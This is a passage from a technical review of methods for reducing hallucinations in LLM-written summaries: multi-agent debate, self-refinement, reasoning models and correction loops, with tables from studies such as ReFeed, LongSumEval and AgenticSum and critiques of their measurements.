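Adding agents had little effect on the hallucination rate. Jang and colleagues increased each multi-agent system from three agents to seven, using the strongest and weakest models on two of the tasks. Only one of the 12 resulting changes was clear. On average, the rate rose by 0.5 points on exam questions and fell by 0.2 points on questions about discharge notes.

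Replacing the aggregator had a much larger effect. The researchers kept the hierarchy's existing proposals and had a different model write the final answer. The table shows the percentage of claims in the final explanation that contradicted the reference material.

| Proposals from | Aggregator | Exam questions | Discharge notes | Finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | 14.8 | 12.9 | 36.3 |
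| Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5.4-mini | 4.4 | 3.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1 | 1.9 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4 | 2.1 | 12.3 |

With GPT-5.4-mini as aggregator, the Llama group's rate fell by 66% to 77%, but only to about the level of GPT-5.4-mini alone. On the exam questions, GPT-5.4-mini alone had a rate of 4.2%, so the six Llama agents added nothing useful there. The aggregator receives the original question and any source document along with the proposals, so GPT-5.4-mini may have produced the answer without relying on the proposals.

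Llama, a weak aggregator, did just as well when the proposals came from the strong model. It could probably get this result by copying, since all the proposals it read were fairly good. Choosing well from a mixture of good and bad proposals would be harder. On logic puzzles, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that weaker models were poor at judging their peers' arguments. GPT-4o became slightly less accurate when it debated with a small Llama model about summaries.

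These results suggest using the strongest available model for at least one important step, rather than relying on a group of weak models to make up for its absence. Ferreira and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about mixed teams of small models on short-answer questions, where accuracy depended on the models' capability, not their diversity.

### One ability or two?

In every multi-agent system that Jang and colleagues tested, at least one agent rewrites existing text. When all the agents are copies of one model, this is close to self-refinement, except that the feedback comes from disagreements among the copies. Both methods may therefore depend on how well a model revises text once it has a sign of an error. If so, a model that can't correct errors when someone points them out shouldn't gain much from debate either.

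To test this, the researchers gave each model a list of the false or unsupported statements in its earlier explanation. The list included the type of each error and, for exam questions, the evidence against the statement. The model then answered the question again without seeing the rest of its earlier explanation.

GPT-5.4-mini cut its contradictions on the exam questions from 4.2% to 2.0% of claims, and DeepSeek from 5.6% to 3.8%. Both also reduced other types of error. Qwen clearly improved only on these contradictions, which fell from 9.0% to 7.2%. Llama didn't clearly improve on anything. It removed most of the cases where its explanation contradicted itself, but introduced new ones at about twice the rate of the other models.

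The table compares these results with the average effect of working in a group, in percentage points. The feedback column averages the three most common types of error.

| Model | Hallucination rate alone, exam questions | Change from working in a group | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 20% | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | +1.3 | −0.7 |
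| Llama 3.2 3B | 30% | +1.7 | +0.3 |

The models that gained most from feedback also did best in groups. Two rankings of four models would match exactly by chance one time in 24.

But the models' initial hallucination rates on the exam questions follow the same order, so a general difference in strength could explain both results without any special ability to revise. DeepSeek fits the theory poorly, since it used feedback well but gained nothing on average from working in a group. The models in the experiment were also told what their errors were, whereas agents in a debate must find them first.

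Another problem is that, to measure the effect of feedback, the researchers re-ran only the answers with flagged errors and counted the rest as unchanged. Suppose every answer has a one-in-four chance of containing an error. Of 200 answers, about 50 will contain one. If the model answers those 50 questions again without feedback, only 12 or 13 of the new answers will contain an error, so the total falls by about three quarters through luck alone.

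Luck would have a smaller effect in practice because real errors cluster on difficult questions, but it would favour the stronger models, which had fewer answers to redo. On the questions about discharge notes, GPT-5.4-mini redid about 50 of its 200 answers and Llama about 130. The paper doesn't report a second attempt without feedback, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the feedback. The finding that Llama didn't improve is more convincing, because luck should have helped it too.

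### Reasoning models and refinement on summaries

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5, work through a problem at length before they answer. They may check and revise a summary during this process, which could make a separate refinement loop unnecessary.

*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) tested these three models on 100 documents from each of eight collections, including news stories, chats, scientific papers and novels. It also tested GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason in this way, with a plain prompt and with eight other strategies, including a self-refinement loop called iterative refinement.

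The table shows average AlignScore results for faithfulness, with and without two example summaries in the prompt. The last column shows BERTScore, which measures how close a summary is in meaning to a reference summary. All scores are out of 100.

| Method | Faithfulness, no examples | Faithfulness, two examples | Similarity to reference, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 72.2 | 57.6 | 85.2 |
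| GPT-4.1, iterative refinement | 60.1 | 59.5 | 85.7 |
| o1 | 65.7 | 65.4 | 83.8 |
| o3 | 69.6 | 63.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 72.9 | 70.0 | 82.5 |

When GPT-4.1 refined its summaries without examples, most of the large apparent drop in faithfulness came from one collection, the CNN and Daily Mail news stories, where the plain prompt scored 83.5 and refinement 8.5. If that collection is left out, the plain prompt averages 70.6 and refinement 67.8. The score of 8.5 is hard to believe, because another automatic checker, SummaC, showed a much smaller fall on the same news summaries, from 45.5 to 41.0.

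Without the news stories, GPT-5 also loses its small lead over the plain prompt, scoring 70.2 to GPT-4.1's 70.6. With two examples, GPT-5 has a large lead, and refinement scores slightly higher than the plain prompt.

Other figures in the study also look wrong. On the novels, eight of the 12 methods scored above 95 without examples, while the other four, including o1, scored between 67 and 73. On how-to articles, the same four methods scored between 76 and 95, and the other eight scored below 48. It seems more likely that the researchers scored the two groups differently than that the methods differ so much. One of the four also has identical faithfulness scores with and without examples, which suggests a copying error.

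Across the 12 methods, Yuan and Zhang found a correlation of −0.685 between similarity to the reference and faithfulness, and concluded that there is a trade-off between quality and faithfulness. The exact correlation is not very reliable, since it is based on these same scores, and even in their study the plain prompt did well on both measures. But a refinement loop still needs a separate test of faithfulness, because refinement moved GPT-4.1's summaries slightly closer to the references in both settings, whether or not their faithfulness score improved.

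Two PhD students also rated some of the summaries on a five-point scale. For faithfulness, they gave GPT-5's summaries an average of 4.42 and those from GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt 4.22. They didn't rate any summaries from the refinement loop.

### Can a model reason too much?

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 differ in more than reasoning, so Yuan and Zhang also varied how much GPT-5 reasoned, from minimal to high. On how-to articles, scientific papers and tables, AlignScore fell as reasoning increased, and SummaC fell less steeply. The summaries stayed about equally close to the references.

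They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a budget of 0, 256 or 1,024 reasoning tokens.

| Reasoning tokens | News: AlignScore | News: SummaC | Papers: AlignScore | Papers: SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2 | 32.2 | 87.8 | 48.3 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 32.8 | 97.6 | 47.6 |
| 1,024 | 52.8 | 31.8 | 74.7 | 53.2 |

AlignScore was highest with a small amount of reasoning. On scientific papers, however, the largest reasoning budget had the worst AlignScore and the best SummaC score. Because the two metrics gave such different results for the same summaries, it is hard to say whether the extra reasoning did any harm.

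Reasoning may reduce some errors and add others. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 on artificial worlds in which the correct answers are known. When the models reasoned first, they made fewer errors about what they could read directly from the text (1.1% instead of 2.8% for Sonnet, and 1.7% instead of 3.7% for Opus). But they made more errors about what would happen next (24.0% instead of 19.7% for Sonnet, and 25.2% instead of 20.1% for Opus). *HalluWorld* suggests that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps.

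If this carries over to summaries, a reasoning model should be good at detecting that the council put off its vote on the bus lane. It might also be more likely to add that commuters will have to wait longer for faster buses, which isn't in the source document.

### Is one pass by a reasoning model enough?

Reasoning models still make errors that need correcting. In Vectara's ranking, the reasoning models Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 had hallucination rates above 10%. But such rankings depend on the test and the detector. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates from a different detector, a language model that is shown examples of errors marked by people. On this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 6.7% and a newer version of DeepSeek-R1 had 9.8%, both lower than GPT-4.1's 11.9%. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, had a slightly higher rate than GPT-4.1, at 12.5%.

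A model may miss the same errors again when it checks its own summary, so remaining errors don't prove that a correction loop would help. To test whether it does, researchers would need to compare one reasoning model's single-pass summaries with versions corrected by self-refinement or debate, ideally using the same total number of tokens. Neither study made this comparison, because Yuan and Zhang used refinement only with GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, and Jang and colleagues turned reasoning off.

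Liu and colleagues ran the closest test on newer models, using the five from their main comparison, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model summarised 120 documents, then reread each document and its draft summary, looked for inaccuracies, unjustified statements and missing points, and wrote a new version. They limited every answer to 1,024 tokens, so the models probably could do little reasoning before answering.

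Human raters judged human-written summaries more faithful than the models' ordinary summaries in 68% of comparisons, and more faithful than the revised ones in 64%. The lower win rate for people means that the models did better after revision, although the paper treats it as a loss for the models. The improvement is small enough to be chance. Having the models list the main claims and their supporting evidence before writing helped about as much, reducing the human win rate to 65% without a second pass.

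## What else changes when a summary is corrected?

Faithfulness scores don't account for missing information, so they can rise when a correction removes useful facts. They also don't measure whether the text has become vaguer or harder to read. The two closest comparisons of correction methods, by Wadhwa and colleagues and by Wan and colleagues, measured only faithfulness.

### Four corrections of one sentence

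The unfaithful bus-lane summary was "On 3 May the council approved the bus-lane plan, which will cut delays by a tenth." A faithfulness checker would probably pass any of these replacements:

| Correction | New text | Words changed | Key facts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | On 3 May the council discussed the bus-lane plan, which one councillor thought might cut delays by a tenth. | 5 | 2 of 3 |
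| Deletion | On 3 May the council discussed the bus-lane plan. | 8 | 1 of 3 |
| Hedging | The council apparently considered a bus-lane plan, which could possibly affect delays. | 12 | 0 of 3 |
| Copying | The three sentences of the source, word for word. | 20 | 3 of 3 |

The third column gives the edit distance, the fewest words you have to insert, delete or replace to turn the old text into the new one. The key facts are the discussion on 3 May, the councillor's guess about delays and the postponed vote.

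*ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines completeness as the share of the source's key facts that a summary includes. On this measure, the repair scores 67% and the deletion scores 33%. Edit distance alone is less reliable, because deletion is sometimes the right repair. For example, if a summary claims that the mayor praised the plan but the source doesn't mention the mayor, the claim must be deleted, and deleting it doesn't lower completeness.

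The conciseness score is the share of sentences that contain a key fact. The hedged version is correctly penalized with a score of 0%, but the copied source scores 100%. Detecting that the copy isn't a summary would require a word count.

Averages can also hide new errors. If two of ten sentences are unfaithful, the summary scores 80%. A rewrite that fixes both but introduces an error into a correct sentence scores 90%, and deleting the two bad sentences scores 100%. Adding true sentences also raises the score without fixing anything. A summary with one error in four sentences goes from 75% to 83% if it gains two true sentences.

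Real edits show signs of this problem. Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025), in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, had models correct news summaries for which human corrections already existed. On a 0-to-1 measure of shared words, the uncorrected summaries scored 0.76 against the human corrections, while Llama 3.3 70B's versions scored only 0.71. The model evidently made changes that people hadn't thought necessary. Yet one automatic checker gave its versions 2.67 for faithfulness and the human corrections 2.55, while another rated the human corrections higher. The model's "editing success rate" of 98.75% doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it counts every unfaithful summary that the model changed, whether or not the change was right.

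### Faithfulness, completeness and conciseness together

Yun and colleagues compared giving a model feedback on one quality of a summary with giving it feedback on three qualities at once. The test summaries came from nine summarisers and covered nine kinds of document. Llama 3.1 8B supplied the feedback and made the corrections, and GPT-4o scored the results as percentages.

| Feedback | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
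|---|---|---|---|
| None (original summaries) | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 |
| Faithfulness only | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| Completeness only | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 |
| Conciseness only | 76.7 | 44.2 | 86.3 |
| All three, in separate prompts | 78.4 | 51.5 | 84.8 |
| All three, step by step in one conversation | 78.9 | 53.2 | 80.0 |
| All three, in one prompt | 80.1 | 56.0 | 83.6 |
| ReFeed | 82.7 | 60.0 | 83.4 |
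| Detect, critique, refine | 81.2 | 42.8 | 76.7 |

The method in the last row, adapted from Wadhwa and colleagues, raised faithfulness by 3.2 points but lowered completeness by 3.6, in summaries that already left out more than half the key facts. ACUEval, another method aimed only at faithfulness, raised faithfulness by 2.8 points and lowered completeness by 2.6. The loss isn't inevitable, since completeness fell by only half a point with plain feedback on faithfulness, and that drop could be chance.

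Feedback on completeness alone improved all three scores and gave a slightly higher average than any untrained method that targeted all three qualities. Some of the gain in faithfulness may come from adding true sentences, as in the example above, rather than from fixing false ones.

ReFeed is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on about 7,700 worked examples from a larger reasoning model. In these examples, the larger model processes all the feedback together, rechecks feedback that looks wrong, and revises a fix for one quality if it would make another worse. The researchers kept only examples in which the new summary improved on all three scores.

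The order of the feedback mattered a good deal when the model handled one quality at a time in separate prompts. Completeness was 63.2 when feedback on missing facts came last and 55.3 when feedback on conciseness came last, so later corrections partly undid earlier ones. Across all the orders tested, completeness varied by 7.9 points with separate prompts, 1.5 with a single prompt and 0.5 with ReFeed.

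Poor feedback hurt every method somewhat. When the feedback came from the 8B version of Llama instead of the 70B version, the single-prompt method lost 3.2 points of faithfulness and 4.0 of completeness, while ReFeed lost 1.9 and 2.5 points, respectively.

The feedback and the grades came from the same checking procedure, run with different models, which probably favours all these methods. But three postgraduate students who checked summaries of 15% of the documents found similar improvements. By their count, ReFeed raised faithfulness from 77.4 to 87.3, completeness from 42.8 to 54.2 and conciseness from 80.6 to 88.7. The students agreed only modestly on factual errors (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45), so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

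### Adding facts to long summaries

*LongSumEval* shows that adding facts can also make a summary less faithful. To find omissions, Nguyen and colleagues have a model write 6 to 12 questions about the source document and try to answer them from the summary. The coverage score is the share of questions the model can answer, and the unanswered ones serve as feedback on what to add.

Coverage rose on all five collections, by between 9% and 40%. It rose from 0.53 to 0.59 on the long arXiv papers, but this was also the collection where consistency with the source fell. The researchers suggest that a model looking for missing facts in a long document picks up loosely related material. The consistency score may also have fallen because it compares the wording of answers, so a correct paraphrase can lower it.

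Nguyen and colleagues found better results when they looked only at arXiv summaries that started with low consistency. Consistency in this group rose from 0.54 to 0.69 and coverage from 0.47 to 0.59, though a group chosen for low scores tends to improve anyway. They recommend refining only summaries that fall below a threshold, and correcting errors before adding facts, although the added facts would still need checking. The loop they tested adds facts first and then corrects errors.

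Three people examined 450 of the questions and 390 of the answers, but not the refined summaries. They found that 98% of the questions were answerable from the source and that 99% of the answers with any content were correct. However, only 60% of the question sets covered everything important, so a summary could contain the answer to every question and still leave out something important.

### Leaving good summaries alone

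*LLM-ReSum* already uses a threshold, so it leaves most summaries unchanged. The table shows the average grades, out of 5, of the few poor drafts before and after refinement.

| Collection | Clarity | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 4.05 → 4.25 | 3.20 → 4.25 | 3.30 → 4.20 |
| Daily Mail | 4.00 → 4.50 | 3.83 → 4.17 | 3.00 → 4.17 |
| arXiv | 3.00 → 4.50 | 4.00 → 4.50 | 4.00 → 4.50 |
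| PubMed | 4.00 → 4.33 | 3.00 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 4.00 |
| Patents | 4.00 → 4.33 | 3.00 → 4.00 | 3.67 → 4.00 |

These gains are less impressive than they look, because the averages are consistent with groups of only about 20, six, two, three and three summaries. The loop also stops once every grade reaches 4, so if the same model gave the final grades, this rule would produce final averages of 4 or a little more.

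The human comparison covered 30 documents each from news, scientific papers and patents. Evaluators preferred the refined version overall in 89% of cases, but for clarity in only 46%. The other 54% includes ties as well as preferences for the draft. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that refinement sometimes makes readable text needlessly complicated.

These preferences are hard to reconcile with the grades. If nearly every draft passed and the documents were a random sample, most pairs should have been identical, yet evaluators usually preferred the refined version. The paper also reports three evaluators in the text but 29 in a table.

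### Limits on editing

The simplest safeguard is to tell the model to change as little as possible. Grammar correction has long had the same problem, and its standard tests penalize a wrong change more than a missed error, according to *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025). That seems a sensible rule for summaries too, at least where most sentences are already faithful.

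Instructing the model to make minimal edits isn't enough by itself. In the study by Wadhwa and colleagues, GPT-4 was given this instruction and still changed 92% of the interview summaries, compared with 49% when it had to leave unflagged sentences alone. None of the studies described here tested the same loop with and without the instruction, so its effect is unknown.

Another safeguard is to check each new version. In Lee and colleagues' system, a critic grades the summary from 1 to 5, and an editor rewrites it unless the grade is 5. The critic then grades the new version, so it may catch errors the editor introduced. Most summaries passed within four rounds, and the researchers report that faithfulness improved by about 50% between the first round and the last.

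Stopping at a grade of 4 led to worse results, which is a reason to doubt the looser threshold in *LLM-ReSum*. Running the critic and the editor in separate sessions also helped, as the editor changed far fewer of the unfaithful summaries when they shared one. The critic's balanced accuracy was 75% at best, so its approval doesn't guarantee a faithful summary.

### Separate agents for separate jobs

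AgenticSum, the clinical system by Piya and Beheshti, combines several of these safeguards. It uses five agents:

1. A selector keeps the source sentences that seem most relevant.
2. A writer drafts a summary from them.
3. A detector flags sentences that the full source doesn't support, or that the model wrote while paying little attention to the source.
4. A fixer revises the flagged sentences.
5. A supervisor decides whether to run another round, but never edits the text.

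A Llama model graded the summaries from 1 to 5. On hospital records, AgenticSum scored better than a single prompt on hallucination severity (1.88 versus 2.11, where lower is better) and completeness (3.43 versus 3.25), but worse on coherence (3.88 versus 4.38). Patching individual sentences may have made the text read less smoothly, but AgenticSum also wrote from a shortened source, which could also have lowered coherence.

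The fixer receives only the selected sentences, so it may lack the evidence to repair an error and have to delete the statement instead. The loop also stops when the detector flags nothing new. If the fixer fails to change a bad sentence, the detector flags it again, the loop ends, and the system returns the summary with the error still in it.

Piya and Beheshti also tested the system without its supervisor. Adding the supervisor raised one word-overlap score from 11.4 to 21.6, a surprisingly large effect for an agent that only decides when to stop. But they measured only similarity to reference summaries, so the test doesn't show whether separating the roles made the summaries more faithful.

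### Does debate have the same side effects?

AgenticSum's five agents each do a different job and pass on the result, without debating. The fixer can't tell the detector that a flagged sentence is correct, and no other agent offers a competing answer. We can therefore learn little about the side effects of debate from those of AgenticSum, though a debate could replace one step of such a pipeline, as it does in the system by Wan and colleagues.

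None of the debate studies described here measured how many key facts a corrected summary lost or how much correct text the agents changed. Wan and colleagues say they did not assess coherence or relevance. Koupaee and colleagues, who used debate to detect errors, told their agents that a summary stays faithful even if it omits crucial details. That is the right rule for judging faithfulness, but agents that follow it would not flag the shortened bus-lane summary.

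Debate may do some damage to a summary. In the biographies that Du and colleagues studied, agents tended to drop facts they disagreed about, and in the test by Jeong and colleagues, the overall quality of chatbot replies fell after debate. Debate with opposite starting positions also raised more false alarms than a single model, and each false alarm could lead to an unnecessary edit. Selecting from candidate summaries is probably safer than free rewriting because agents don't reword the text in every round, but they might still favour the shortest candidate, since it contains the fewest statements to dispute.

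Wan and colleagues' full recipe scored 3.2 points higher than a single copy of GPT-4o on the MediaSum interviews. This gain could come from better repairs or from more deletions. Researchers could find out by counting the key facts in both sets of corrected summaries and the words each method changed in sentences that were already faithful.
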